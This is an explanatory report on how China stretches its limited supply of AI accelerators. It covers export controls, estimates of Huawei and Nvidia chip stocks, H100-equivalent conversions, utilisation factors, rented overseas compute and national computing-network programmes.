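# How China's national computing programmes stretch domestic and stockpiled U.S. AI chips

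## What does it mean to stretch a limited supply of AI chips?

Artificial intelligence models run on accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic they need, which people in the trade also call cards. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the U.S. company Nvidia, such as the H100. Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese line. Since October 2022, U.S. export controls have restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China, at first based on their arithmetic performance and the speed of their network connections. Washington tightened the limits a year later, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

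Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough replacements for U.S. AI chips, so governments and companies in China also try to get more work out of the chips they have. Some of these are domestic, and others are U.S. chips that buyers stockpiled before a rule or a shortage cut off supply. Buyers also stockpiled foreign-made parts for Chinese chips in the same way.

In January 2026 the Beijing model developer Zhipu limited sales of a coding subscription because new users had strained its computing supply (Cui, *算力资源紧张,国产AI如何补上“关键一环*). Yet many of China's AI computing centres, the data centres that house accelerators, have spare capacity. Customers used only 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025 (a card-hour is one accelerator available or in use for one hour), according to figures in *全国500座智算中心*, an article by the WeChat publication 赛格大道 (2026). The article also cites Alibaba's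 chief executive as saying that almost no card in the company's cloud is idle.

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Zheng explained that computing capacity is not interchangeable. A firm that needs one large cluster for a month cannot use scattered small ones, and a chip that is idle at night can't help meet peak demand in the afternoon. Liang (2026) adds in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that incompatible software and poor scheduling leave lower- and mid-tier chips underused while advanced ones run short.

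### The hardware and the models

In an accelerator, a piece of silicon called the logic die does the arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, explains in a study of Huawei's chips that the die's speed depends on how many arithmetic units it holds, how quickly they operate and whether data reach them in time.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data to the logic die. Manufacturers stack memory dies beside it and connect the two with thousands of tiny wires. HBM delivers data far faster than ordinary memory, which connects to the logic die through a circuit board.

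Large models need many chips at once, which have to exchange intermediate results over a network. While one chip waits for another, its arithmetic units do nothing. Data moves much more slowly between racks than within one. In one current Nvidia system, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the other 71 chips in its rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second to chips outside it.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running enormous amounts of data through it. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) using about 16,000 H100 chips over 54 days, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on AI computing centres from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, can often be done with much smaller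 groups of chips.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data the chip moves. In decode, the model generates the answer token by token and repeatedly fetches its parameters from memory, so memory speed tends to limit how fast it can generate tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It can therefore have a very large number of parameters while using only a small part of them to process each token. The chips must still store every expert in memory, and when the experts are on different chips, tokens must move between chips.

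### EFLOPS and H100-equivalents

Chinese officials measure computing capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by China's industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, equates this with about 500,000 mainstream server processors or two million laptops. At the end of September 2026, China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing, the official term for AI computing. That was 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026).

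Analysts outside China more often count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's peak, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

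Converting between the two units depends on the number format, because a chip calculates faster with shorter numbers. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones. CAICT gave its national total for June 2025, 788 EFLOPS, in 16-bit terms. If the September 2026 total follows the same convention, it equals roughly 2.6 million H100s. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals about 1.3 million. Neither estimate accounts for chips that sit idle.

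### Why peak arithmetic is a poor measure of useful capacity

Both units describe the peak rate on a chip's specification sheet. Neither includes memory, which can matter greatly. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules, giving it little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth. A hundred H20s count as only about 15 H100-equivalents, yet ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving inference.

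Huawei's current chip is a clearer example, because it comes in two versions with the same logic die. Each scores about half an H100-equivalent, but according to Epoch AI, the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory, while the 950DT moves 4. If a model had to read 80 gigabytes of parameters for each step of decode, the 950DT could take at most 50 steps a second and the 950PR at most 20, however fast their arithmetic. Operators ease this limit by serving many users with each step, but the 950DT remains two and a half times as fast until there are enough users for arithmetic to become the constraint.

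The software that directs chips and the links between them can matter as much as the number of chips. A cluster of 1,000 cards with weak links and crude scheduling may do less work than a well-tuned cluster of 200, according to Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), a commentary on whether China has overbuilt computing capacity. This is a commentator's comparison and may be extreme, but measurements on Nvidia hardware make it more plausible. Epoch AI cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which one inference program produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and another produced 9,228, on the same type of rack and at the same response speed for each user.

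Model FLOPS utilisation, a standard measure for training, is the ratio of the operations that training actually uses to the operations the chips could in theory perform. CAICT's survey of industry practice found that 40 to 50 per cent counts as fairly good, and that some operators exceed 50 per cent under particular conditions. Even a well-run cluster with no idle hours will therefore usually deliver about half of its official capacity or less.

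### Four factors

A simple identity separates these effects:

useful computation = number of chips × peak rate per chip × share of hours in use × share of peak achieved while running

The result is an average rate in the same unit as the peak. A chip counts as in use whenever it has a job, even if its arithmetic units are waiting for data, and that waiting lowers the last factor instead.

A hypothetical centre owns 10,000 chips, each with a peak of one thousandth of an EFLOPS, so it advertises 10 EFLOPS. The chips have work for 50 per cent of the hours and achieve 20 per cent of their peak while they run, so useful computation is 10 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 EFLOPS. If the owner finds enough customers to fill 80 per cent of the hours, useful computation rises to 1.6 EFLOPS. If better software then doubles the share of peak to 40 per cent, it rises to 3.2 EFLOPS. Without either improvement, the owner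 would have needed 32,000 chips to reach the same output.

Practitioners in China reason in much the same way. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, multiplies nominal capacity by an efficiency coefficient (how fast the chips run) and a load coefficient (how full they are). Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), an article warning of a computing bubble, reports that Zhang puts the national averages at 0.6 and 0.5, which leaves 30 per cent of nominal capacity. The 0.6 looks high against CAICT's finding that 40 to 50 per cent is a good result in training. Zhang's coefficient probably measures something looser than model FLOPS utilisation, so the 30 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate.

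Published "utilisation" rates need similar caution. The industry ministry's figure for June 2026 was 71.4 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), but it covers computing facilities nationwide and does not directly measure how long AI chips are in use. Guancha lists five meanings of the word. The share of installed machines that are switched on is close to the third factor, and the share of training throughput that remains after waiting and breakdowns is close to the fourth, but the share of racks with equipment in them is not close to either.

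Each kind of measure acts mainly on one part of the calculation:

| Quantity | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | Purchases, stockpiles, domestic production |
| Peak rate per chip | Chip design and manufacturing |
| Share of hours in use | Shared computing networks, subsidies for users |
| Share of peak achieved while running | Faster links, larger connected systems, better software |
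| Computation needed per answer (outside the identity) | Model design |

Export controls most directly affect the first two rows, while the national and local programmes work largely on the third. A shared network lets a customer in one city find and rent idle chips in another. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report on computing as a service, describes platforms that list capacity from many owners, sell it in standard units such as the card-hour and send each job to suitable hardware. Computing vouchers, one form of subsidy, pay part of a firm's bill for rented computing, so that firms that could not afford the full price use chip time that would otherwise be wasted.

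Construction subsidies add chips, but if demand does not grow too, the share of hours that chips are in use falls. Huxiu blames such local support for attracting investors who built centres without real demand.

The gains are also limited because a chip can't be used more than 100 per cent of the time. Leading platforms already use 90 to 95 per cent of their capacity, according to the same article's figures, so they have almost nothing to gain from better matching of work to chips. Many small and medium-sized centres use 20 to 30 per cent and could in principle triple their output, but how much they can achieve depends on whether their idle chips suit the available work.

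System and software design affects the fourth factor. Huawei and others connect hundreds or thousands of accelerators through a very fast internal network to form a supernode, which works almost as one machine, so the chips spend less time waiting for one another. Tuning the software can raise output further. China Telecom's Guangdong branch tuned a large DeepSeek model for a supernode of Ascend chips and raised the output per card by 2.5 to 4.3 times, depending on the task, according to CAICT. Gains that large partly reflect how poorly the system ran before tuning.

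The factors also interfere with one another. A scheduler that fills idle hours by splitting one training job between distant cities raises the third factor, but it may lower the fourth by making the chips wait longer for data. Multiplying the best reported figure for each factor would therefore overstate what a real system can do.

Model design can reduce the computation each answer requires, while leaving the amount of useful computation unchanged. If an answer takes a thousandth of an EFLOPS for one second, a centre with 1 EFLOPS of useful computation can produce 1,000 answers a second. With a model that needs half as much arithmetic, the same chips can produce 2,000. The main example is mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A hypothetical one with 600 billion parameters that uses 30 billion for each token needs roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic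 of a model that uses all 600 billion.

The saving can make the hardware look worse, because chips now have to send tokens to experts on other chips, which may lower the share of peak performance they achieve. If that share fell by half, the chips would perform half as many operations as before but still produce ten times as many answers, which is worthwhile provided the answers are as good.

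## Which AI chips does China have?

China's AI computing comes from four main sources. Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips while U.S. rules allowed it, and a few bought more under licence in 2026. Huawei built many of its accelerators from logic dies and memory stockpiled from Taiwan and South Korea, while its newer chips rely mostly on Chinese factories. Chinese firms also rent chips in data centres abroad. Smuggled chips add to the supply, but outsiders can only estimate how many there are.

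ChinaTalk estimated what each source had supplied by about the end of 2025. Its count does not separate Chinese chips by where their parts came from.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
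| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. The estimate for legal purchases is the most certain, because Nvidia and its U.S. rival AMD are public companies that report their sales. Rented chips are the largest item and one of the least certain.

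### U.S. rules and the chips they let through

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a U.S. think tank. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers had acquired about 198,000 A100s by then. The A100 dates from 2020 and is much slower than later chips, so those A100s count as only 62,000 H100-equivalents.

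Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits with the A800 and H800, which had slower network connections to comply but almost the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100. In one year, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. The H800s alone added nearly twice as much arithmetic capacity as all the A100s.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, restricted both chips by setting much stricter limits on computing power. A companion rule restricted more types of chipmaking equipment from 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, and Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million before sales ended in April 2025. H20s make up roughly three-quarters of the foreign AI chips that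 China bought legally, but less than half of those chips' total computing power.

In December 2024 Washington also restricted exports of HBM, which mainly hurt Chinese chip designers. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS abandoned the rule two days before that deadline. The agency also warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate U.S. controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

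### Huawei's chips and their foreign parts

Huawei-designed chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk lists for Chinese chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes second with an estimated 470,000 cards, but each has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they add 70,500 H100-equivalents.

Much of Huawei's share depended on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, that found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and HBM from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C needs two dies, so this was enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs if Huawei used no dies in other models.

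Memory was harder to get. McGuire reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The U.S. Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 Ascend chips, a number McGuire had used as a deliberately aggressive assumption. The estimates probably differ because the forecasters disagreed about how much foreign memory Huawei had stockpiled.

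For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips. It divides them by the memory they use:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-speed memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM from the stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

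The 950PR number comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and Epoch AI calculated the others from estimated memory supplies. The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected to ship, although Epoch AI calls the exact mix uncertain.

These 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. The third that use foreign HBM provide about two-fifths of the computing power, because the 910C is faster than the newer 950, which has smaller dies that are easier to manufacture. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its foreign stockpile during 2026. Huawei could lose much of that output in 2027 unless Chinese memory makers expand quickly or it obtains more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

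The 950PR is the closest to being a wholly Chinese chip. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of its logic dies, but SMIC's capacity is also limited. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC's advanced production line can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while Chinese demand is at least 4.2 million. It puts Huawei's share of the line at about 43 per cent, or 1.1 million chips. That is close to the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's model, though 赛格大道 does not explain how it reached its numbers. The other designers share the remaining capacity, and they also need memory.

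Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s in computing power. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of that computing power, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, because Huawei makes a quarter as many chips and its flagship has about a seventh of the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's B300 (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The difference is probably larger in practice, because Nvidia's more mature software lets its chips run closer to their peak speed. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, so this comparison doesn't directly measure the gap between China and the United States.

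Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030, with the cause gradually shifting from memory supply to chip performance. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei by 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly three times to nine.

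### Have any H200s reached China?

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an upgraded H100 with faster memory and the same peak arithmetic, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS reviews export applications case by case. The chips come from TSMC in Taiwan but must pass through the United States for laboratory tests, where they presumably incur a 25 per cent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Exporters must also show that the combined processing performance of the chips they send is at most half that of the chips U.S. customers receive for domestic use, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains.

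Washington had approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the first batches arrived over the summer, with about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent.

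By then, Beijing was restricting the supply of U.S. chips more than Washington was. Chinese authorities issued import licences case by case, and most of each company's U.S. allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In late August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

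By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, so the mainland total was in the tens of thousands. Another 600,000 were still in Hong Kong, two unnamed people told Reuters, whose story AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those 600,000 chips equal two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year.

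The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the H200's generation, in the quarter ended 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Based on prices in the earlier AsiaOne story, an eight-card H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, or roughly $38,000 a card. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 63,000 cards, or about 126,000 at half the price. Deliveries had only begun that summer, so earlier quarters probably add little. Either the sources overstated the stockpile or most of it came from outside Nvidia's reported sales.

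Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and did not include them in its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new board chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

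### The dispute over selling them

McGuire, who opposes the sales, argues that the H200 would relieve China's shortage of computing power, the one shortage that holds its AI back. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. If Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could provide before 2028 or 2029. With those chips, four large companies could each build a data centre containing 750,000 H200s, nearly three times the size of the largest one running when McGuire wrote.

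The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued that the H200, a Hopper chip, was still useful despite its older design. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, and developers had kept using earlier generations for about four years to train leading models.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months to loosen the controls. He argued publicly that bans give Huawei the Chinese market and push Chinese developers away from U.S. hardware and software. McGuire acknowledges that worry about Huawei's rise helped persuade the Trump administration, but argues that Huawei is falling further behind.

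Epoch AI's model supports McGuire's argument in the short term. Memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make in 2026, so Huawei could not serve many more customers even if Nvidia sold nothing. Nvidia's argument is stronger in the long term, because a protected market gives Chinese chip designers revenue and programmers a reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

Beijing seems to share that view. The *Financial Times* reported in August that Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep H200s outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. *The Information* reported in July that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, all for training, and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Central rules on domestic content also encourage the use of Chinese chips.

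In December 2025 McGuire called China's earlier refusal to import H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win better chips. Washington then offered better chips, but Beijing still withheld approval for large imports, which makes that explanation less convincing.

Chinese companies want more Nvidia hardware. An H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, the stock of U.S. chips in China will grow substantially even without the H200.

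### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips without importing them, by sending its work to a data centre in another country. ChinaTalk estimates that such access provided about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of its estimate for China's total. It assigned ranges to known projects, added an allowance for undiscovered ones, and took the median result of a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. The biggest variable was a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

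The estimate at least fits within the world's supply. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent. That figure excludes chips sold to China, chips sold to companies without cloud businesses and chips reserved for leading U.S. labs. China's share would be about 11 per cent of the 9 million.

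ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use chips in foreign data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This objection looks weak for a run that fits inside one data centre, because the chips there exchange data with one another thousands of times for every message they send to China. One reader of the estimate made a similar point and suggested that Chinese restrictions on moving user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. 赛格大道 says offshore computing has been an important support for China's leading models over the past two years, and that developers value it most for the initial stage of training, which needs very stable chips.

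U.S. rules covered this computing only in part. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is elsewhere. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms could obtain chips without a licence, Quartz (2026) reported. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Chinese firms could still rent chips owned by others.

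BIS addressed renting in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one. It is far below ChinaTalk's estimate of a million, so the rule should cover nearly all the large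 clusters.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Its effect on the existing stock will depend on how many licences BIS grants and whether data-centre owners believe the threat. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past deployments legally contestable. If China lost all its rented chips, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million.

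### How well the estimates agree

ChinaTalk published a second estimate that used a different method. Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing that Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two authors compared results only after they had finished. The match is reassuring, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude.

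Estimates of how many chips China has can change easily as new evidence of smuggling appears. ChinaTalk's simulation first gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China in 2025, then 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. For all years through 2025, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a higher median of 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It describes this as roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. If Epoch AI was counting only chips inside China, the comparable ChinaTalk total is 1.8 million, so the totals are close even though the smuggling estimates differ by almost half.

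None of these counts subtracts chips that have worn out.

### What does the official figure count?

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Xinhua does not give the number format, but the growth rate implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, which matches the 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision that the government's CAICT institute reported for that month. The 2026 figure is therefore almost certainly also 16-bit, which makes it equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s.

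Outside estimates also suggest that the official figure does not measure 8-bit performance. ChinaTalk estimates that there were 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025. Adding half of Huawei's expected output for 2026 brings the total to nearly 2.3 million by June 2026. If the official figure measured 8-bit performance, it would equal only 1.1 million H100-equivalents, far below either number.

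It is less clear which machines officials count. The June figure is part of a total of 2,450 EFLOPS that 赛格大道 attributes to the National Data Administration, so the other 265 EFLOPS presumably come from ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers. The June figure measures capacity within the country, so it should also exclude chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The published numbers do not show whether it includes smuggled cards, clusters that companies reserve for their own use, or equipment that is installed but not yet switched on.

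The growth of the series suggests that its coverage has changed. The growth rate reported for September 2026 implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate cites an official speech that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of that year. China would then have added 536 EFLOPS in three months, equal to about 540,000 H100s. Epoch AI's high estimate of Huawei's production for all of 2025 is about 600,000 H100-equivalents. New chips alone are unlikely to explain the increase, so officials probably also began to count machines already running, or recorded many earlier installations at the end of the year.

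## What has the central government ordered and built?

In 2021, before the first U.S. controls on AI chips, China's central government named eight regions as computing hubs. The plan that named them dealt mostly with ordinary data centres. Later documents added a network to connect the hubs, much larger targets for AI computing and a stronger preference for Chinese chips. Wang and Wu (2026) report in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, a People's Daily article, that the eight regions held more than 80 per cent of China's AI computing capacity by the end of March 2026.

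### East Data, West Computing

Most demand for computing comes from eastern China, where new data centres are expensive to build. The west has land and cheap energy but few customers. The 2021 implementation plan for computing hubs was meant to match eastern demand with western land and energy by concentrating large data centres in chosen regions. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a U.S. think tank, four bodies issued the plan: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner; the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission; the industry ministry; and the National Energy Administration.

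The East Data, West Computing programme officially began on 17 February 2022, according to Hanso (2025) in *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian think tank. Its eight hubs contain ten clusters of data centres.

| Hub | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
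| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

Under the 2021 plan, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia prioritise work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis. The other four hubs have many users nearby and handle more of the work that needs a quick response. Data should take no more than 20 milliseconds to travel one way between a cluster and its users, or 10 milliseconds for data centres inside cities. The plan lists AI inference among the clusters' tasks but does not mention training.

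The agencies were already worried about overbuilding. They allowed at most two clusters in a hub that crosses provincial borders and one in a hub within a single province. They also told local governments to set entry standards to avoid "blind" investment. Regions outside the hubs were supposed to build only moderate capacity for local needs. To attract projects to the clusters, the agencies offered help with energy quotas and first access to pilot schemes.

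The network largely met the plan's speed targets. By mid-2025, data took at most 20 milliseconds to travel between hubs and at most 5 milliseconds between a cluster and the main cities around it, according to figures released at the 2025 China computing conference.

### Connecting the hubs

In October 2023 the industry ministry and five other bodies set a target for total computing capacity, which Hanso gives as 300 EFLOPS by 2025, measured with 32-bit numbers. China had 197 EFLOPS in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. In June 2025 officials counted 788 EFLOPS of AI computing, but they measured it with 16-bit numbers, which chips process faster, so the difference between 788 and 300 doesn't show by how much China beat the target.

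Two months later, five agencies, including the NDRC and the new National Data Administration, issued "opinions", or policy guidance, on building a national computing network. The hubs were to provide more than 60 per cent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The opinions also called for new data centres in the hubs to get 80 per cent of their electricity from green sources, according to Global Times' *China aims to establish a comprehensive computing power infrastructure system by 2025* (2023). They set no numerical targets for making computing cheaper and easier to use, or for making core technologies "basically safe and reliable".

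For AI computing, the hubs probably passed the 60 per cent target. Wang and Wu report that a monitoring system at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen covered 1,370 EFLOPS in spring 2026, about 72 per cent of the national total, which implies about 1,900 EFLOPS nationwide. The hubs held 80 per cent of that, or about 1,520 EFLOPS. Even if all 788 EFLOPS counted nationally in June 2025 were already in the hubs, the hubs would have supplied about 730 of the 1,110 EFLOPS added since then, or 66 per cent. Some of that increase may come from counting more existing machines, and the target also covered ordinary computing.

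In January 2025 the NDRC, the National Data Administration and the industry ministry released the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*. Their main aim was a national catalogue through which organisations could find and use data held by governments, companies and individuals. The agencies planned to run pilots and set common standards by 2026, link data networks with computing facilities in 2027 and 2028, and finish the main structure by 2029.

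A short chapter on computing includes measures that could help China use its chips better. The agencies promised a national platform to monitor and dispatch computing, links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between hubs and areas of high demand, and lower charges for sending data between east and west. They also encouraged research into large models that need less computation. But the chapter sets no capacity target. The guidelines also don't name the ministries responsible for carrying them out, according to an introduction to the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

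The industry ministry's 2025 interconnection plan has firmer deadlines. By 2026 the ministry wanted to connect the "public" capacity of China's leading computing companies, which seems to mean the capacity they offer to outside customers. By 2028 it wanted to link nearly all such capacity in the country through common standards. According to Xinhua, by June 2026 the government had approved 17 regional interconnection nodes, and China had more than 70 transmission corridors between the hubs and other key regions. A national service platform, where customers can buy computing, was also adding provincial platforms. These numbers measure connections, not how much the connected chips are used.

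### The 15th Five-Year Plan and the Six Networks

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is China's main economic plan through 2030. Its computing section covers both new construction and better use of existing capacity. The government will speed up work on the hub clusters and study whether to build very large AI clusters. It will also improve national monitoring and scheduling, support government purchases of computing services and chip rental, and reduce costs for small companies. The section sets no capacity target, but the plan's general rule for infrastructure, given elsewhere, is to build moderately but not excessively ahead of demand.

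Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China believes U.S. export controls explain the emphasis on efficiency. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Schaefer argues that China is trying to get more from its hardware in three ways. A national network sends work to underused data centres, central planners stop local officials from building where there is no demand, and companies move from their own server rooms to large public clouds.

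Schaefer cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. The rate probably measures how widely organisations use cloud services, since Schaefer attributes the gap to state companies and agencies that run their own systems. Operators of small installations compete with the big clouds for scarce AI chips and usually manage them less well. Schaefer explains that the state would focus on this problem because officials can directly change where data centres go and how companies share them, but can do little to speed up the engineering work that better Chinese chips now depend on.

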